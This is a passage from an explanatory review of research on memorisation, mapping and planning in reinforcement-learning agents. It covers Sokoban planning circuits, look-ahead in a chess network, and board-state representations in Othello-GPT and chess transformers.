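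Wijmans and colleagues conclude that these agents had memorised the shortest paths. With fixed coordinates, each position reading identifies one spot in the house, so training can store the right direction for each spot and goal in the network's weights. For an agent that trains in hundreds of houses with shifting coordinates, the same reading might mean a hallway on one trip and a wall on the next. The weights can then store only a way of working out the right direction during a trip, and the agent must keep what it learns in its activations until the trip ends.

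The single-house agents may have had a map even though they failed in new houses. In their own house they could reach a goal from many starting points, as a place learner can. Their weights might have contained a map of that house, or just a stored action for each combination of position and goal. Either would be useless elsewhere, just as a rat that knows one maze perfectly can get lost in another. Closing a door in the familiar house would help to show which the agents had learned, but the researchers did not try it.

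The control shows that the network and training method do not always produce an agent that can explore and remember a new house. The researchers switched to a single house and fixed coordinates at the same time, so the result does not show which change made the difference. An agent trained in one house with shifting coordinates would have to work out its location from its collisions, so it might still learn to use its memory.

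### Replaying a list of actions

The single-house agents still used their position at every step, so their control was closed-loop. An agent can sometimes do well with no feedback. Researchers often test agents on Atari 2600 games with the Arcade Learning Environment. In the original version of this software, each game always started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results.

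Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute, designed to exploit games in which the same actions always lead to the same outcome. It stores its past games as a tree in which each branch is a sequence of actions and the screens that followed. Because outcomes never vary, it can learn the value of a branch from one attempt. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better sequence.

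The Brute records the screens, but they add no information to the list of actions, because the actions determine what appears. It also doesn't use similarities between screens, so it can't apply what it learned in one branch to a nearly identical situation in another. In an earlier evaluation, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to expose memorised action sequences. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

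They compared the Brute with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values from the screen. The table gives average scores at the end of training on 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
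| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as the DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it lost most of its score in every game, while the DQN's scores changed little. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well when the only randomness is the number of idle steps at the start of each game, because everything after that remains predictable.

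Open-loop control can also be a reasonable solution to a task. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated bodies walk, hop or swim by moving each joint in a fixed rhythm:

target angle = a sin(θ + φ) + b

Here θ advances with time, a sets the size of the swing, b sets its centre, and φ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The rhythm has one speed for each half of the cycle. The formula doesn't depend on what the body senses, so a computer can calculate all the target angles in advance. A search program tuned about a dozen such numbers for each body.

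Across five standard tasks, the open-loop method did about as well as PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm whose networks had about 800 times as many parameters. It did worse than SAC, a stronger algorithm. Noise or a fault in one sensor sharply reduced SAC's performance but had no effect on the open-loop method. Random pushes harmed the open-loop method's performance because it could not respond to them.

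Raffin and colleagues also tested both methods on a four-legged robot after training them only in simulation. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the real robot, while the open-loop method's fell from 0.55 to 0.36. A rhythm can work for walking because the same movements keep working on level ground. In an unfamiliar house, the correct turn depends on where the walls are, so a fixed list of actions cannot solve the blind agents' task.

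### Memorised mazes that pass the test

Sticky actions are much less useful for detecting memorisation in neural networks. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 10 to 10,000 simple grid mazes and tested them on new ones. The mazes contained some objects to collect and others to avoid, and the highest possible score was 2.1.

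| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

All four sets of agents had perfect training scores, even though they performed differently on new mazes. To measure how much the agents could memorise, the researchers then randomised the objects' values. An object's appearance no longer indicated whether it was worth collecting or harmful in a given maze, so an agent could do well only by remembering the values for each maze. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still scored 2.0 on them.

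The researchers then tested agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting points or both. Agents that had failed on new mazes still scored highly. Unlike the Brute, these agents chose each action based on what they saw, so when a repeated action moved them slightly off course, they could still respond well to the new view. Sticky actions therefore don't reveal whether an agent has memorised the right responses for a particular maze. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on separate mazes to find that out.

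Adding randomness during training did not prevent memorisation either. Agents trained with random starts did slightly better on new mazes, but they could still learn the random object values almost perfectly. Sticky actions gave similar results.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger benefit in CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. They trained agents on 500 levels and sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. This improved scores on new levels more than any standard remedy for overfitting they tried. They expected the effect to vary between games, and to be smaller in games that are already unpredictable.

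The design of the network also affects how well an agent handles new mazes. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to every part of an image, with networks that have separate connections for each part. A convolutional network that has learned to recognise a useful object in one corner can more easily recognise it in another. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, the convolutional networks scored 2.0 on new mazes and the others scored 1.6, although both had perfect scores in training.

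### How many levels are enough?

Cobbe and colleagues also measured how many levels an agent must train on before it does as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In one experiment, agents with recurrent networks searched for a goal in mazes up to 25 cells wide, seeing only the 9 × 9 cells around them.

| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
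| 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

The gap closed only with more than 64,000 mazes. Training scores also rose as the number of mazes grew, although each agent trained for the same number of steps and so saw each maze less often. Cobbe and colleagues found the same trend in a harder version of CoinRun. They suggest that a larger set offers a better range of easy and hard levels, which helps agents learn skills that work on all of them.

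The number of levels needed varies widely between tasks. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found that five random starting conditions were enough for a simulated arm to learn to throw a ball into a box placed anywhere. When they added four more boxes and told the arm which one to aim for, 100 starting conditions were not enough.

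Network size matters as well. With 4,000 CoinRun levels, a small network scored 78.4 on new levels and a larger one 95.9.

*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) similarly found that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, but more than 10,000 were necessary in Procgen, a more varied collection of computer-generated games.

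The standard Procgen tests use far fewer levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommended training on 500 levels and reported heavy overfitting in most of the games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses a common version with only 200. With so few levels, researchers can see which methods generalise from limited experience, but they can infer little from an agent's failure about what it would learn from more varied levels.

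An agent that scores well on new levels cannot have memorised them, but it does not necessarily have a map. It could instead have learned a general rule for searching mazes, such as the Bug algorithm.

### Foraging in a new world

More recently, researchers have looked for maps in agents that must do more than reach a single goal. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in a grid world 96 cells wide. The agents could see only a 9 × 11 patch at a time, and had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Eating used up the food in a place, so they had to move on and come back later. The layout changed every episode.

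The agents were model-free and had a recurrent memory of 512 units. For much of the early training, they mostly stayed near their starting point, then quite abruptly began to travel further. Fully trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops, then returned by direct routes to places where they had found food.

The researchers analysed which food patch an agent chose, judging the choice 50 steps before each meal. Agents favoured patches that they had visited more recently and where they had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more food animals. The weights were frozen during these tests, so the agents must have relied on information from the current episode. Agents without a recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

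A linear probe could estimate an agent's position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future better than a guess based on average movement. It worked for positions relative to the starting point (allocentric) but not for positions relative to the agent (egocentric). Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of memory and planning.

Predicting an agent's future positions is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because its current position alone gives some indication of where it will go next. An agent near the eastern edge, for example, can't go much further east. The comparison with average movement does not rule out this explanation.

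The position code also depended heavily on the training method. The researchers had trained these agents to predict their own position as well as to survive. When they trained agents without this extra task, the probe did no better than chance. Those agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones, and their patterns of movement hardly changed. The researchers describe the agents' planning-like behaviour as emergent, but the readable position code came partly from training the agents to predict their position. Agents without the extra task must have navigated either with a position code that the linear probe could not read or by some other means.

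### What variety, randomness and memory contribute

Variety in training makes it harder for an agent to store the answer for each place in its weights. Too little variety resembles one of Tolman's conditions for narrow maps, too many repetitions of the original path. The CoinRun agents that never saw the same level twice met about 2 million levels in training. With the same amount of training, an agent limited to 100 levels would have played each one roughly 20,000 times. Overtraining may affect rats and agents somewhat differently, though. Packard and McGaugh's overtrained rats still had a memory of the place that they could use when the habit failed, and none of the agent experiments tested whether an overtrained agent also keeps a second solution.

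Randomness in an agent's actions mainly forces the agent to respond to what it observes. In CoinRun, randomness also helped agents cope with new levels, perhaps because they encountered situations they would otherwise have missed. But an agent can respond to every view by memorising a response to each one, so randomness is a poor substitute for training on new layouts.

Memory lets an agent use what it has just discovered about an unfamiliar place. Removing it severely impaired both the blind agents and the foragers. This is loosely comparable to brain damage, another of Tolman's conditions. Memory is not enough, though, since the single-house agents had the same recurrent network as the others but learned nothing that helped them in a new house.

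Tolman also thought that too few cues would lead to narrow maps. The blind agents seem to contradict him, because they had almost no senses yet provided clearer evidence of a map than sighted agents did. But they always knew their exact position and heading, which a rat has to work out partly from the cues in the room. They lacked only information that would have let them avoid walls without remembering them. Cues to an agent's position may therefore encourage mapping, and an agent may not need a map if it can sense where to step next. Researchers could test this by giving blind agents less accurate position readings and limiting how far sighted agents can see.

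Tolman's remaining condition was overly strong motivation or frustration. None of these studies varied anything similar, such as the size of the reward or the penalty for taking too long.

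## Can an agent trained without a model of its world learn to plan?

The foraging agents provided only weak evidence of planning. Researchers have found stronger evidence in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent that doesn't look ahead can make a level impossible to finish.

### A game with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small grid with walls and must push every box onto a target square. When it steps into a box, the box moves one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the agent can no longer finish the level.

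A push can earn the agent a reward and still make the level impossible to finish. The agent usually earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. If a target lies at the mouth of a corridor, pushing a box onto it earns a point but may also cut the agent off from another box at the far end.

Researchers generate the levels by computer, usually with four boxes, and test agents on levels that were not used in training. As with new mazes, an agent that succeeds cannot be relying on memorised moves, but it could still be following general rules about walls and boxes rather than planning.

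### More computation before each move

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of activations for each square. At each update, the network combines a square's activations with those of its neighbours and with a summary of the whole board. The main version has three such recurrent layers and makes three passes, called ticks, through all of them before each move.

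The agent learned through model-free training, without being given the rules of the game or a search procedure. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels. A large feedforward network solved 96%, an agent that simulates the future with an explicit model solved 84%, and a network with value iteration built into its design solved 56%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from relatively few examples and do better with more computing time. When they trained the agent on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version of the agent. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

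Researchers tested the effect of thinking time by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. The board doesn't change during these steps, so the improvement must come from the extra computation. A simpler recurrent network did not benefit from the extra steps.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this benefit emerged fairly early in the training of a similar agent, within 70 million steps. It then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve more of the medium levels without waiting.

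### Three conditions for planning

These behaviours suggest planning, but complex learned heuristics might also produce them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the internals of a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels on 8 × 8 boards.

Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually require an explicit world model, which a model-free agent lacks by definition. Bush and colleagues required only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions in some way. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

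- it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences
- the plans influence what it does.

They looked for plans in the form of two quantities for each square: the side from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target and the agent will push it straight there. The next push direction is "right" for the box's square and the two squares after it, and "never" for the target, because the box will stay there.

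The researchers trained linear probes to read these values from the agent's memory. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always guessing "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given value and rarely assigns that value wrongly. The best possible score is 1. The table shows the scores for the next push from probes of the agent's second layer.

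| Direction of next push | Probe on the agent's memory | Probe on the raw input |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Left | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The raw-input probe was unlikely to score well because its input covered only the square itself. When both probes received a 3 × 3 patch, the raw-input scores rose to about 0.4, still far below the 0.93 or more for the agent's memory. Even this baseline covers only nearby squares, while the memory combines information from the whole board, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the agent plans. The probes for the agent's own movements scored slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.84 on single squares in the last layer.

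Bush and colleagues also tried to predict which action the agent would take one to ten steps later. Probes on the agent's memory did only a little better than probes on the raw input. The plan therefore seems to be a set of directions, each tied to one square, rather than a timed list such as "left, left, up, right". An agent that has stored "at the centre, go east" also has a direction tied to a place, but it learned that direction in training, whereas the DRC agent produces new directions for each level.

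### How the plans grow and change

Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows after each tick and saw the plans form. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, which is efficient when both the start and the goal are known.

Some early plans were bad, and the agent replaced them. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box and target. A few ticks later, it planned a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that could go elsewhere.

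The researchers selected these examples from levels they had designed, but they also measured the improvement over 1,000 ordinary episodes. When they made the agent wait for five steps, its decoded plan matched its later behaviour increasingly closely over the 15 extra ticks.

A further test used the corridor trap described earlier, with corridors from 2 to 14 squares long. An agent can avoid the trap only if it considers the box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridors were shortest, but needed three waiting steps to solve that many when they were longest. If it had simply learned not to block corridors, their length should have made little difference. The delay would fit an agent that searches backwards from the far end and needs more ticks to cover a longer distance.

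The researchers also changed walls partway through a level. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found a detour in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent took it in three examples and kept to the longer route in two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

An obstacle changes the agent's planned moves for squares it has not yet reached. This is evidence against a memorised sequence, whose later moves would stay the same whether or not they would work. A learned response to each view is harder to rule out, because the agent sees the whole board and a new wall changes the view. The waiting tests help because the plan improves while the view stays the same, and a fixed response to the view would not change.

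### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. It normally chose the short option.

They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations at each square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction that led along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates with those of edits from randomly initialised probes.

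| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the squares on the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it. Success rates fell without the "never" edits, especially for the agent's own path. The high success rates for that path therefore came partly from closing off the short route, not only from giving the agent a new one.

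Another experiment avoids this problem because the edits improved the agent's performance, which general disruption is much less likely to do. The researchers used 200 levels with a corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. They edited its plan to make it step into the corridor or push the nearest box out of the way. The agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

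### The circuit that builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a DRC agent builds its plans. They studied a separately trained network on 10 × 10 boards. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. They found that 59 of these channels represent future paths. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box there will move right.

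The network builds a path in several stages:

1. It activates path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Learned filters extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The filters for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the path. These can spread back along it and erase it, leaving room for an alternative.
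4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both paths remained.

They also tested how much the agent relied on these channels by erasing what each had stored from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

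Editing the path channels also changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing along a probe's direction. For channels that represent the agent's movements, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%, respectively. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also picked up channels that correlate with the plan but do not control it.

Their account also suggested how to make the network handle larger boards. When they multiplied the strength of the path-extending filters by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. They reported only one such level, but the result is a good test of the explanation because they chose the change based on what they thought the filters did. They found the same kinds of filters in four other trained networks.

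The filters contain part of a transition model, since they encode where a push takes a box and that walls block it. The network learned this from rewards alone. However, it does not seem to calculate the length of each path. It usually takes the shorter path because the two ends of that path meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take a longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. This label depends partly on treating the path activations as values, and they acknowledge that the activations differ in several ways from ordinary action values.

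### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. They removed the search and examined the network, a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and chooses a move in a single pass.

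This network was trained to match the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine, so its training was not model-free. The experiments therefore test whether it learned to do some of the lookahead itself.

The test used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

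They first used activation patching, replacing the network's activations one square at a time with those from a slightly changed board, such as one with a piece removed. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations at the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the squares where these two moves land, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

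They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often linked the second move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links at once had a much smaller effect. A simple probe identified where the player's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

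Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not show that the network compares alternatives. Their puzzles were also unusually hard and often involved sacrifices. The results were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, so some of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

Cruz (2025) addressed some of these gaps in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The chess network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and seemed to consider more than one line of play, but how it looked ahead varied greatly with the position.

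### When look-ahead loses to caution

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the correct move at an intermediate layer but chose another at the end.

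They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found similar but somewhat weaker signs of look-ahead. Among the failures, the correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe positions.

To test whether this caution caused the failures, the researchers edited the activations so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

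The training objective does not seem to explain the mistakes. The researchers ran the kind of search used to train the network, and that search gave an average of 93.1% of its weight to the correct move. They suggest that the network learned a preference for safety that works in most games and applied it where it does not work. Packard and McGaugh's overtrained rats showed a similar conflict.

### Are these plans just heuristics?

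The Sokoban circuit consists of simple local rules, such as extending a path by a square and stopping at a wall. Such rules can be called heuristics and still amount to planning if applying them repeatedly works out where actions lead, as it does in ordinary search programs. The Sokoban agents' rules do this, at least for pushing boxes. The paths depend on the layout of the current level, problems further along can change the first move, and longer corridors take more computation.

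The agents therefore meet Bush and colleagues' three conditions, but their planning is narrow and imperfect. They can miss a newly opened route, and they break ties with built-in biases instead of comparing costs.

The chess evidence supports look-ahead in difficult positions, but it is also consistent with greater use of heuristics. The network may use pattern recognition in many ordinary positions, and its bias toward safe moves can override the result of its look-ahead.

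### Beyond small, visible boards

A DRC agent's memory has a place for each square of the board, which makes it well suited to representing paths on a grid. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a feedforward network, which has no recurrent memory, but its layers kept the grid layout too. They also report preliminary evidence of planning in Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts that chase the agent. Whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment remains open.

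Sokoban also suits bidirectional search unusually well, because the boxes and targets mark where each path should start and end. Each action has a predictable result, and the agent sees the entire level from the beginning. By contrast, an agent in an unfamiliar house may have to plan through rooms it has not seen and revise its map as it goes.

The blind agents had to remember a layout, and the Sokoban agents had to plan on a visible one, but none of these experiments examined the plans of an agent that had to do both. Researchers could start to study this by hiding part of a Sokoban board until the agent gets close. They could then check whether its planned paths extend through squares that it remembers but can no longer see, and whether discovering a wall changes earlier parts of the plan.

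## Do transformers trained on game moves keep track of the board?

Unlike the Sokoban agents, which received the whole board as input, a transformer trained on lists of moves receives only the moves. If its activations represent the board, it must have computed that representation from the moves.

### Learning Othello from lists of squares

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using games to study whether language models track state, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the exact position from the moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) then used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess.

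Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves reveals which squares are occupied, but working out who holds them takes much more computation because a disc can change colour many times.

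The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million weights. It receives a game as a list of moves, each represented by a token for one of the 60 squares where players can place discs. Nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. The network's only task is to predict the next move.

Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The best prediction in such a game is an equal probability for every legal move, so knowing how to win would not have improved the network's predictions. They trained another version on about 112,000 championship games. The table shows how often each network's top prediction was illegal, and the lowest error rate among probes that classified each square as black, white or empty.

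| Network | Illegal top prediction | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

To test whether the network was memorising games, the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. After training on the remaining games, the network's top prediction was still an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

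The nonlinear probe may have done some of the computation itself, but it got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, so training on moves must have made the board much easier to recover.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They kept the list of moves the same but adjusted the network's activations, from a middle layer onwards, until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the legal moves on the new board with an equal number of the network's most probable predictions.

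Each illegal move among the predictions and each legal move missing from them counted as an error, so one wrong prediction added two errors. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the edits, or about six wrong predictions per hundred boards. Its predictions from before the edits, scored against the edited boards, averaged 2.68 errors.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 boards that cannot arise in legal play, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised which moves follow these boards, because no game contains them. It could still have been applying rules about small parts of the board, since changing one disc affects only the lines that run through it.

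### Whose disc is it?

The linear probes did badly because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The label for a disc that stays black therefore switches after every move.

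Suppose that u is 1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Suppose also that t is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then:

colour = u × t

A linear probe can add multiples of u and t, but it can't multiply them together. A nonlinear probe can approximate their product, which explains why it does better with black and white.

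When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurements with stricter baselines. Knowing where players had placed discs was enough to explain the linear probe's accuracy on the black and white labels. On the "mine" and "yours" labels, the probe closed 92% of the gap between the strictest baseline and perfect accuracy.

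*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes this as an egocentric view of the board, but only the ownership of the discs is egocentric. The squares keep fixed positions, as places do in an allocentric map.

The new labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer. After they changed a disc's owner, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. After they erased a disc, it averaged 0.02, compared with 2.73.

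### A network trained on human chess

Nanda and colleagues had poor results with a network trained on human Othello games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the network had been trained on too few games. Karvonen trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, which the networks processed one character at a time. The larger network had 16 layers and made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games it played, each differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

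A linear probe identified the contents of a square, including the type of piece and its owner, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen also trained a probe to distinguish strong players (Elo ratings above 2050) from weak ones (below 1550). It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. An estimate of skill helps the network because strong and weak players choose different moves.

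Karvonen then deleted a piece from the network's internal board, choosing one the network was about to move. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves would have been legal with that piece gone, mostly because the network still moved it. After the edit, 92% were legal.

This test is less demanding than the Othello one, because a network could do well just by avoiding the deleted piece. But about 15% of the edited network's moves were illegal on the real board, and Karvonen found that these moved pieces onto occupied squares. The network seems to have treated the deleted piece's square as empty, at least sometimes. The edits were not perfectly precise, because they also made the probe's readings of other pieces less clear.

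Changing the skill estimate changed how well the network played. When games began with 20 random moves, the network beat the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish 16.7% of the time. Adding the direction for high skill raised this to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random opening made the game look like one between weak players, so the network predicted weak moves. Its usual play therefore didn't show its full ability. None of these experiments tested whether the network looked ahead like the chess network in the previous section.

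### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They linked the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy and found similar features across models, so the result does not depend on one small network.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on more than one set of rules. In the NoMidFlip variant, a move changes only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. In DelFlank, a move removes the trapped discs, and a player can place a disc next to any of their own. The same list of moves can therefore produce different boards under different rules.

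A network trained on ordinary Othello and one of these variants used much the same internal board for both. Chawla and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary Othello and used its directions to edit the network's internal board in the variant. The edits worked almost as well as those from a probe trained on the variant, even for DelFlank, which has a different rule for which moves are legal. The internal board is therefore probably more than a summary of the moves ordinary Othello allows.

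Early in a game, a list of moves may be legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip. Chawla and colleagues found that in the network trained on both games, a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers selected which rules to apply. Before any edit, 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Editing the circuit could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

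A network was also trained on two versions of ordinary Othello in which the same token meant different squares. The two sets of board directions looked unrelated until a rotation aligned them with a similarity of 0.98. Random directions reached only 0.68 after the same procedure. The network had learned the same arrangement for both versions, even though they used different tokens for the squares.

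The network did not always track both boards. DelFlank allows so many games that very few of them stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. In those that did, the network tracked the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. It seems to track a board when doing so helped often enough in training.

### A bag of local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT must calculate the board differently from a simple Othello program, which would update the board after each move in turn. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so it can't use one layer per move.

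A 2024 analysis proposed that OthelloGPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron from that analysis. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's internal board towards that player owning B4, C4 and D4.

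This rule is often correct, but not always. Suppose B4 already belonged to the player who moved to A4, while C4 belonged to the other player. The move traps nothing between A4 and B4, so C4 keeps its owner, but the rule would still push the network toward the wrong owner for C4. Other parts of the network have to correct the mistake. The 2024 analysis also found that this neuron did not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

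Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in one late layer. The questions often described a line of discs that made a particular move legal.

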